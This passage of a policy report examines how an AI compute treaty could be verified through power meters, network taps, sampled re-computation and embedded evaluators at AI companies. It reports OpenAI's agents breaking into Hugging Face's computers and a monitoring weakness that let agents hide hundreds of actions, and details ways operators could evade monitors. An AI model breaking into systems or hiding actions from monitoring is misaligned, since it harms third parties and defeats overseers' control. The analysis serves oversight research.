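The false-alarm figure is limited evidence because the chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours. It spent only 28 minutes answering requests. There were no false alarms in that time, but such a short test can't rule out a rate as high as about six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour at a site with 10,000 chips. Monitors would have to combine evidence across chips, which nobody has tested with this method.

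This kind of alarm signals undeclared work, and the program reacted just as strongly when that work had nothing to do with AI. It would suit an agreement under which operators declare everything they run. The 10^26 rule lets operators leave much of their work undeclared, so most alarms would not concern a violation. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors then investigate.

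Monitors should also record declared work over several days. When Kimpson used recordings from a single day, the program flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. If monitors forget to record a declared job, the program will usually raise alarms almost continuously while that job runs, and they will notice the mistake. Other errors are more dangerous because they make the program miss training without raising any false alarms. Monitors therefore have to be sure what the chip is doing while they record. They should also have the operator occasionally run known training to check that the program still reacts to it.

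### What a power reading cannot show

The 10^26 rule concerns the size of a training run, which a monitor can't determine from a rhythm in the power draw. The total energy used seems a better guide, since every operation takes some energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much a monitor could learn from this total.

The energy that a site uses is

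declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead.

A power monitor measures only the total power draw. On an A100, the energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25, mostly depending on the number format, and by a factor of two even when the format was fixed. The same reading could therefore come from energy-intensive declared work alone, or from less energy-intensive declared work with hidden work running alongside it.

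In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could have done in the whole period. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do more operations per second in some formats than in the declared one. This is an upper bound, but the researchers also constructed a work schedule that hid at least 41%. When they assumed the monitor had much more help, including the ability to repeat the declared work under observed conditions, the upper bound fell to 5.9%.

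If the A100 result also holds for H100s, even 5.9% of a year's capacity at a site with 100,000 chips is about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly twice the threshold. Even with all that extra help, monitors could use energy readings to rule out a forbidden run within a year only at sites with fewer than about 54,000 chips. With the meter alone and the 116% bound, the limit would be about 2,700 chips.

A regular rhythm in power use does not prove training either. In their study of facility meters, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five kinds of load that cycle like training but are not training, including a non-AI calculation running in a loop, requests arriving at regular intervals, and a power controller switching up and down. Every detection rule they tried labelled at least 97% of these records as training. Researchers searching for gravitational waves have a similar problem with interference from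 their own equipment, so they keep a list of known sources. Monitors could keep such a list for each data centre, but they would need access to the hardware to compile it.

A better meter would help with some of these loads, but if two jobs draw exactly the same power from moment to moment, a monitor with only the power readings cannot tell them apart. One of the five simulated loads did all the work of training and then discarded the resulting model, so its power use was the same as that of real training.

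For the same reason, monitors cannot tell from a power reading which model a company is training, what data it is using or what the model is for. A chatbot and a model for designing weapons could draw power in the same pattern. If an agreement requires a safety test or bans training for a certain purpose, monitors have to check compliance by other means, such as examining the records of the computation or talking to the staff.

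The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two are converging, and that developers can improve a model's output by giving it more computation when it answers. Some training already includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model writes many answers, and the developer's software then adjusts the model according to how good they were. For much of that time the chips do the same work as when they serve customers, so a meter may find little or no training rhythm for long stretches.

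## Checking what was computed

Chip counts and power readings cannot show which model a data centre is running, but some rules would depend on knowing this. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo Design, a hardware firm that builds monitoring equipment, gives three examples of claims a state might have to prove: that certain chips do only inference, that the model running on them has passed agreed tests, and that training follows agreed code and data.

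To check an operator's claim about what it computed, a monitor needs to know the inputs and outputs and confirm that the declared model or training code turns one into the other. The operator will not hand over all of this, because it includes the model and customers' data. Under the main proposals, the operator therefore keeps the data but commits to a record that it cannot change later. Monitors then test a small random part of the record in a secure room.

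*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from MIRI, contains the most detailed published design. The design assumes that the two sides are hostile states with excellent hackers and that neither trusts chips supplied by the other. Cankaya considers a run's total FLOP too coarse a measure for rules about which models may run, so the design records enough to identify each pass of data through a model.

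### Committing to a record

The commitment uses a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of digits called a hash. The same data always produces the same hash. Nobody can work out the data from the hash or, in practice, find different data with the same hash. An operator can therefore commit to data without showing it by giving the monitor its hash. If the monitor later asks to test that data, the operator has to produce the original, because anything else would give a different hash.

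The hash has to be long enough that two pieces of data don't share one by accident. If there are *N* possible hashes, the first accidental match comes on average after about

√(π*N* / 2)

pieces of data. A data-centre link running at 400 gigabits a second can carry up to 595 million small packets a second. With 64-bit hashes, the first match would come after about nine seconds. With 128-bit hashes it would take about 1,200 years, so Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a report on laboratory tests, sets 128 bits as the minimum.

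### Copying the traffic

An operator could commit to an invented record as easily as to a true one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes computing the hashes from the traffic itself, using network taps on every wire carrying information between the cluster and the outside world.

The part of a tap that copies the data can be as simple as two fused strands of glass, which split the light in an optical cable between the original route and a second one. The splitter has no electronics, so both sides can inspect it with a microscope. A separate device on the second route computes the hashes and sends them to both the operator and the monitor. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so it can tell at once if the monitor's device sends anything else.

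Companies already use taps on a large scale. Deutsche Börse monitors its Frankfurt exchange network with 60 devices that copy and timestamp traffic, and telephone companies use taps for lawful interception. A tap used to verify an AI treaty would also have to withstand attacks by the operator's government, without revealing secrets to the monitor's government.

The placement of the taps also matters. Baker and colleagues think it would be very difficult to tap the connections of individual chips, which carry terabytes a second. Connections between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second and use more open designs. For inference, Cankaya suggests treating a few hundred chips as one unit and tapping only the link that carries requests in and answers out. Training is harder to monitor this way because thousands of chips constantly exchange data. The monitored unit might have to include the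 whole cluster, or the taps would have to sample the much faster internal links.

The operator stores the traffic and writes a manifest listing what each stretch of hashes represents, such as the answer to a particular request. The manifest is a declaration, like a list of tanks at a barracks, and monitors can check it by sampling.

### What 300 samples can show

Monitors choose their samples after they have received the hashes, so the operator cannot know in advance which parts of the record have to be true. If a share *p* of the recorded segments is false and monitors check *n* of them at random, the chance that they miss every false one is

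(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of the segments are false and monitors check 300, the chance that they find no false ones is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Cankaya gives the chance of catching at least one false segment for several sample sizes.

| Segments checked | If 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

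The total number of segments does not appear in the formula, so 300 samples detect a given share of false segments equally well at a huge site and a small one. Sampling is therefore very good at finding large violations. At a site with 100,000 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 8% of a year's computing. If the operator hid the run with false records, and each segment represented the same amount of computing, about 36 random checks over the year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

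Sampling is far less likely to catch small violations. Cankaya gives the example of an operator with 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If 10,000 of those requests went to a forbidden model, an inspector who checked 300 requests that day would have about a 1 in 5,700 chance of finding any of them. Inspectors could therefore rely on sampling to check compliance with a rule against training large models, but not with a rule against helping a few people build a weapon.

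These figures, like those for tank bases, hold only if a check always exposes any violation present and the record covers all the work. Sampling the record cannot find a computation that was never entered in it.

### Repeating the work

If the monitors pick the answer to one customer's question, the operator supplies the question, the answer and the technical details. A computer checks that these match the hashes, then runs them through the declared model to see whether that model would have given that answer. Language models generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a check can process the whole recorded answer at once, which is faster than generating it again.

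The result may differ slightly even if the operator is honest, because chips round after each operation and the rounding depends on the order of operations. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

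AI chips keep more digits but do far more additions. Servers also process several customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

*DiFR* (2025), a method for checking inference, uses a statistical test to distinguish harmless rounding differences from undeclared changes. The test initially assumes that the operator used the declared model and settings, so any differences come from rounding. The alternative is that the operator used another model, less precise numbers or a different setting for how randomly the model picks tokens. The program measures how far the recorded answer is from what the declared model would produce, and raises an alarm if the distance is above a threshold. To choose the threshold,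 monitors could repeat a lot of inference known to have used the declared model and settings, and see how large the differences get.

Even a good threshold would cause some false alarms. If an honest segment fails the test once in 10,000 times, an honest site has about a 3% chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. With 500 honest sites and one round of checks a day, monitors would get about 15 false alarms daily. If they acted only after two failures at the same site in one round, they would get a false alarm about every four or five days, but the chance of missing a site with 1% false segments would rise from 5% to 20%. Taking more samples would lower the chance of missing such a site. These figures assume that failures are independent, which would be wrong if a faulty server caused many at once.

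Any tolerance also lets a cheat hide some information in the output. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* treats the amount that could be hidden as a quantity monitors could limit. The better a permitted computation predicts each token, the less information about undeclared work the tokens can carry.

Cankaya would rather repeat the computation exactly. This is possible if the operator records the type of chip, the model, the software versions and how it divided the work among the chips. The batch size is the only numerical detail that keeps changing during inference, and it takes one number to record. Cankaya has reproduced the arithmetic of a small model, Qwen3 4B, this way, but with a program that was not built for speed.

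A commenter on the draft objected that exact repetition requires every part of the software to behave predictably and that any update could break this predictability. Cankaya replied that common inference programs already give repeatable results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones.

Monitors could start from a saved copy of the partly trained model, but repeating the training that followed can take a lot of computing. If an operator saves a copy every hour during a 96-day run, repeating 300 of those hours would take about 13% as much computing as the whole run. Cankaya suggests checking inference first and relying on tests of finished models until monitors can check training directly.

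### A computer that neither side has to trust

The computation has to be repeated on a machine that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing facilities "a tall order". According to Cankaya, experts in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

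Cankaya proposes using at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator's side, one by the monitor's and one by a third party. They would sit in a sealed room at the operator's data centre, with no outside connection except a few controlled links. Each cluster would get the same data and run the same check, and no result would leave the room unless their results match. One corrupted cluster could block a result, but a false result could be released only if the others were corrupted too.

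The clusters can also use fast commercial chips that nobody fully trusts. A simple, secure device gives the fast chip the input but not the operator's claimed result, so the chip cannot pass the test by copying it. The device then compares the chip's result with the operator's claim.

Repeating a computation shows which model produced an answer, but not whether the use was lawful. To check that, a person or program must read the request and the answer. Cankaya proposes using AI programs, since millions of samples would be too many for people. Another commenter expected these programs to raise so many false alarms that monitors would learn to ignore them. That seems a serious problem for rules about use, but much less so for a list of approved models, where monitors only need to check whether the model is on the list.

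### Work that leaves no record

Chips could do undeclared work inside the monitored unit without sending anything through the taps. The work is of little use to the operator until some result gets out, but results could also leave through hidden channels such as radio signals or fluctuations on the power line. Monitors would need guards, sensors and perhaps jamming equipment to limit these channels. Cankaya thinks monitors could realistically keep them below a few kilobits a second but not eliminate them.

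At one kilobit a second, sending a trillion-byte model out of the building would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry about twenty words of plain text a second, so the operator could leave the model where it was and send out its answers. Monitors might therefore also want to check what is in the computers' memory.

Baker and colleagues suggest using the taps to confirm that most of a cluster's memory contains certain data, such as an approved model or random numbers. To clear out everything else, monitors would fill the memory with random numbers, then ask for some of them back within a strict time limit. A computer that kept a hidden model would not have room for all of them. It could fetch the missing numbers from another machine, but reading its own memory takes 70–200 billionths of a second, and fetching data from elsewhere takes five to thirty times as long. Nobody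 has yet shown that a device on the network can reliably measure this difference between neighbouring servers.

Cankaya expects that filling a unit's working memory would take tens of minutes and filling its storage drives would take several hours. In an early test by Amodo Design, wiping one rack reportedly took about a day and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, enough to store many large models. Keeping the drives outside the monitored racks might cut the time to under an hour.

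Monitors can also use compute accounting to check that the chips had too little time left over for a violation. Cankaya thinks repeating recorded work would help, because it can show how heavily that work used the chips.

These checks don't cover chips at other sites. The design by Cankaya and colleagues excludes undeclared sites, so it depends on monitors having found nearly all the chips.

### What the monitor could learn

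Under this scheme, the monitor's government routinely receives only hashes and short verdicts. It can roughly estimate the amount of traffic from the hashes, and could learn more from when they arrive. To hide the original timing, the operator can resend the hashes in batches at random times, while the monitor checks that they are unchanged.

The operator's secrets are most at risk in the sealed room, because it holds the model and samples of customers' data alongside computers supplied by a rival state. One-way optical links can stop that state from reading data through the cable it uses to request samples. The verdict can be as short as a yes or no. In nuclear arms control, researchers have built similar systems that measure a warhead's radiation behind a barrier and show inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

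A little information can still escape. A corrupted cluster could deliberately return a different result from the others, and its owner would learn one bit when no verdict was released. At one bit a day, the owner could learn a 256-bit encryption key in less than nine months. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for the room. They prove mathematically that a declared model produced a given answer, without revealing the model or the answer. For large models, they are slow to produce. Cankaya cites a test in which one Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, so 300 proofs would take that chip almost three days. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic that only approximates the chips' calculations, and the standard versions reveal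 how the model is built.

### Is this still observation?

The monitors in this scheme cannot start, stop or change any of the operator's work. The repeats run on separate machines, and the operator's staff supply the samples. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) distinguishes between developers checking a system they control and outsiders checking one that someone else operates, and these monitors are outsiders.

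These monitoring rules affect how a company builds and runs a data centre, even if no monitor ever gives it an order, so the operator may feel that it is subject to more than observation. It has to install taps, store its traffic, record details of its software, control who enters the building and accept a room full of foreign computers. It would also have to give up some software if exact repetition proved as restrictive as its critics fear.

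But these duties come from the agreement, and the monitors cannot add to them. They are the same kind of duty as keeping a register of destroyed tanks, though much more burdensome for the operator. A scheme with passive taps and a sealed room is therefore still observation.

Some additions would need careful drafting to keep inspection observation-only. A passive tap copies light without changing the original signal, but several designs also send all traffic through a device that rewrites parts of the packets to remove hidden messages. A monitor that owned this device could cut the data centre off. The operator could own the device instead, and the monitor could check its output. A right to order memory wipes at any time would also give monitors control, because each wipe interrupts the operator's work. The agreement should therefore fix how often wipes happen and how long they last.

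### How ready the equipment is

By late 2026 most parts of the scheme existed as laboratory tests or designs. Amodo Design tested how quickly ordinary servers can hash traffic by sending artificial traffic over a 400-gigabit link. A server with 32 processor cores kept up when the packets were at least 1,500 bytes, but not when they were much smaller. Current data centres also use 800-gigabit links, and faster ones are arriving.

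Each link would need its own large server, so 10,000 links would need about 480 racks of them. Amodo Design doubts that some regimes would accept this and expects those regimes to need purpose-built chips, which it has not yet tested. A design that taps only the outer links would need fewer servers.

Another problem with the speed results is that the functions that kept up with 1,500-byte packets use a secret key and are not designed to be secure against someone who knows it. In Cankaya's scheme, the operator would need that key to recompute the hashes. BLAKE3, which works without a key, kept up only with 9,000-byte packets, the largest tested.

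Amodo Design is also building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with racks of H100s. A government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring there and publishes both its failures and its successes. These are the right kind of tests, but a rack holds dozens of chips and a large cluster has tens of thousands. No developer has reported testing the complete scheme in a working data centre.

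Amodo Design reviewed the 17 engineering tasks it thinks the scheme requires. According to *Fides*, an open-source software model of parts of the scheme, the review found active work on only a few, and most had not started or were behind schedule. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the unfinished work includes physical inspection and protection against hidden signals. He also argues that calling the system "trustless" is misleading, because the parties would still have to trust the original list of chips, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes.

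The developers' estimates are more optimistic. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology will take one to two years to get ready. The AI Futures Project expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion and to add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors, and to take weeks or months to install. These are targets, and nobody has yet built enough of the system to test them.

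It seems plausible that inference checks could be ready at a few cooperative sites in one to two years, because taps and repeatable inference software already exist. That looks too short for monitoring a hostile state's large training runs. The taps would have to handle much more data, monitors do not yet have a way to recheck training without using a lot of compute, and each side would want time to attack the equipment before relying on it.

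## Outside observers inside AI companies

Since mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI developers, have let outside assessors observe their work. These assessors, called embedded evaluators, work inside the company with agreed access. The technical checks were still in laboratories when this began. Neither company has announced terms that would let an evaluator stop a training run or delay a release.

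The arrangements are the first practical evidence on human observers of AI development, but they are voluntary and do not test a compute treaty. The companies chose the evaluators and can end their access. Under a treaty, some observers would come from a rival state, and the host might have a forbidden run to hide.

### How the companies came to invite them

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The nonprofits METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, sent researchers to OpenAI to investigate. They planned to stay two days but needed six, spread over three visits. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. The researchers also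 had too much material to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised such evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of the accord's four measures, but the one-page text leaves open how to carry it out.

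The table compares the main arrangements.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Meant to match an employee's; details unsettled when announced | Selected models, records and staff, different for each assessor |
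| Staff | Two, escorted | Six | Not reported | Apollo: six; others not reported |
| Duration | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Announced 15 October 2026 | Announced September 2026 | Apollo: four months; Transluce: six weeks at first |
| Publication | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | No company veto; redactions in narrow categories | Unsettled when announced | Apollo: two reports, with possible redactions; Transluce: nothing on internal-only models |
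| Funding | Not reported | METR's own, under Anthropic's plan for nonprofits | Anthropic | Not reported |
| Power to halt work | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which has the widest access. Its six researchers have company laptops and desks, and Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built.

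OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. It will check whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether strong tests bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a model's recorded reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own safety tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is more a contractor than an outside observer because it will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

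Critics say the November terms give assessors far less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, welcomes the agreements but objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This is the most important omission for treaty design, because a monitor's main job is to check conduct against a rule.

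### What the evaluators have found

In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* adds that only about 75–94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If misbehaviour is equally common in the rest of the traffic, even a perfect monitoring system would miss about 6–25% of all misbehaviour.

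OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards. METR and Redwood have not verified this, so the public has only the company's word for it. They tested the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it during their stay, and it had changed by the time they published a summary on 22 October.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. According to CNA, the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and, unlike in some earlier evaluations, could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said the pilot was never meant to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public.

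A METR employee had already spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, and reported several new weaknesses in March 2026. In both cases, one or two outsiders found problems in less than a month. This is good evidence that access to internal systems is useful, although nobody knows how many of the problems the companies' own staff would have found soon afterwards.

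METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It published its review of the section on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings on 20 October, and its review of the section on the risks of automating AI research on 5 November. Results from the November agreements will take longer. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will run until at least mid-March 2027, and Transluce's first six weeks until the end of December.

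### Who controls the report

The terms under which evaluators could publish their findings changed during 2026. In June, METR (2026) disclosed in its post about GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. In September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". But people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's reports.

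Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it did not seek the right to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how a company can influence a report without having a veto. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would know that evidence was missing but not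 what it was.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by stating whether the missing material matters. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers then have to trust METR rather than the companies on this point.

Evaluators' wish to be invited back is harder to deal with. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected their judgement in writing and redacting the report. Inspectors under the CFE Treaty had less reason to worry about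 being invited back, because the treaty gave them a right to return.

### Leaks and other business

The companies' main fear is that evaluators will take trade secrets to a rival. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would be easier to accept if it applied to individuals rather than whole organisations, since METR now has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

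Companies' fear that secrets could leak through outside evaluators has some basis. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But evaluators need some of the information that companies want to keep secret. For example, the method used to train a model may be commercially valuable and may also explain why the model misbehaves.

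Anthropic's choice of Faculty raises a different concern, about independence. Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work, and Faculty belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which already has a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use its Claude models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators include economic and operational independence, and it is difficult to see how Faculty meets them while its parent company earns money from Claude.

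METR is in a stronger position because it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months and does not depend on a fee from Anthropic. It still needs Anthropic to grant it access, which outside funding cannot buy.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them linked the decision to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that the company told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He believes the real reason was his warnings that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking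 too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) includes a statement on X in which OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluation.

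The public accounts do not settle who is right. Either way, employees who see colleagues lose their jobs after working with evaluators may become more careful about what they tell evaluators. Companies also need to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets. An agreement could reduce this conflict by listing in advance what staff may not discuss and protecting them when they discuss anything else. Anthropic's terms for METR contain such a list.

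### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they harm the public. Both kinds of observer read internal documents, talk to staff and learn over months what is normal.

The first difference is scale. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's documents and to leave some unread.

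The larger difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. A bank cannot turn examiners away or choose friendlier ones, and in the United States the regulator can fine it or order it to stop an unsafe practice. If METR's researchers found a dangerous training run, they could tell the company and publish a warning, but they have no regulator behind them that could act on it.

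This difference makes the right to publish more important for METR than for a bank examiner. Examiners' findings about a bank usually stay confidential, because the regulator can use its powers without telling the public. An evaluator without a regulator's backing has little influence beyond publicity and the company's willingness to listen.

Who pays an inspector matters less than whether the payer can stop. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets most of its money from fees on those banks, but a bank that dislikes a report cannot stop paying. Anthropic could probably end its contract with Faculty, so its payments give it more influence over Faculty than the banks have over their supervisor.

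A compute agreement could give observers a legal right of access, which METR lacks, while still limiting them to observation. Participating states would have to admit them while the agreement lasted, and governments would decide how to respond to their findings.

### What people can learn that instruments cannot

An outside evaluator can ask a company why it is training a model, what it plans to train next, and how the model performed in internal tests, none of which a power meter or a network tap can reveal. For its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR (2025) used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report relied on internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used its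 models. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR.

Similar access would help with the 10^26 rule. An evaluator who reads budgets and schedules could learn of a large run months before it starts, whereas a meter can detect it only once the chips are working. The evaluator could also ask staff whether three medium-sized jobs feed into the same model, which power readings cannot show. Staff can give false answers and plans can change, so monitors would still have to compare what they heard with the chip count and the computation records.

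### Work that nobody shows them

Embedded evaluators can easily miss work that the company keeps from them. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If other employees approach Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, which would discourage anyone who wanted to report something in confidence.

If 20 people in a company of 1,000 know about a hidden training run, evaluators who interview 30 randomly chosen employees have about a 46% chance of meeting at least one of them. If the company chooses the 30, it can reduce that chance to zero. Random selection is therefore worth negotiating for, even though an employee who knows about the run may still say nothing. Access to internal messages would also help, because staff write them for each other and faking months of them would take a lot of effort.

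A company can hide as much by narrowing an assessment's scope as by choosing staff carefully. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers one training run, so it would not cover a problem in another. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulties, security risks or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo may find it hard to tell why something was withheld without seeing it.

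Even evaluators with real employee-level access could miss a secret project, since ordinary employees may not know about it. A government could also hide a run from the evaluators by putting it in a state facility, where they have no access.

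## When access is refused or findings are doubtful

In most regimes, getting from an odd observation to a decision about a violation takes five steps:

1. Monitors notice an anomaly, such as a training rhythm in the power use of a site that has declared no large run.
2. They ask the host to explain it.
3. If the answer does not settle the matter, they ask for more access, such as a visit or a rerun of recorded work.
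4. The monitors, a committee of states or individual governments judge whether the host broke the rule.
5. Governments decide what to do about it.

Once their instruments are in place, monitors can notice an anomaly without help. After that, they need the host to answer questions and grant access, and governments to act on what they find. Ukraine asked Russia for an explanation in February 2022 and did not get one, and many OSCE patrols in Donetsk were refused access.

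Doubtful findings also quickly become political. In European arms control, Dunay writes, governments that cannot show that a rival broke the letter of an agreement accuse it of breaking the spirit. They publish more about their rivals' conduct than about their allies', which makes a reliable record hard to build.

A neutral inspectorate can avoid some of this. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed a database of 33 arms control treaties in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. Multilateral treaties used an organisation's inspectors 47.4% of the time and bilateral ones only 4.9%, because two parties usually inspect each other. If the two states with the 10^26 rule inspected each other, the host could dismiss any finding as a rival's accusation.

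### How early is early enough

Arms control negotiators usually call verification adequate if it would detect a violation that matters early enough for the other parties to respond. They still have to decide which violations matter and how long a response takes. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA has settled on a goal of detecting the diversion of roughly one bomb's worth within a month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

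A forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips would take 29 days. If an alarm takes one day, clarification seven, an inspection five and a decision ten, the governments would decide on day 23, six days before the run ends. The table shows how long each step could take before it used up those six days, if the others ran to plan.

| Step | Planned days | Days that would use up all the time |
|---|---|---|
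| Alarm | 1 | 7 |
| Clarification | 7 | 13 |
| Inspection | 5 | 11 |
| Decision | 10 | 16 |

The decision has the least room for delay relative to its length, since a 60% overrun would use up the six days. But clarification is the easiest step for a host to prolong. If the host's first answer is vague and the monitors allow another seven days for a second one, the decision comes on day 30, after the model is finished.

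The size of the site matters even more. With 30,000 chips, the run takes 96 days, and the same procedure would leave the governments 73 days to decide after the inspectors finish. With 200,000 chips, the run takes about two weeks, and the governments would have about a day and a half.

Negotiators can save time by letting inspectors set out as soon as the alarm sounds, without waiting for the host's explanation. That would leave 11 of the 29 days. If governments also agreed on their response beforehand and could decide in two days, 19 days would remain.

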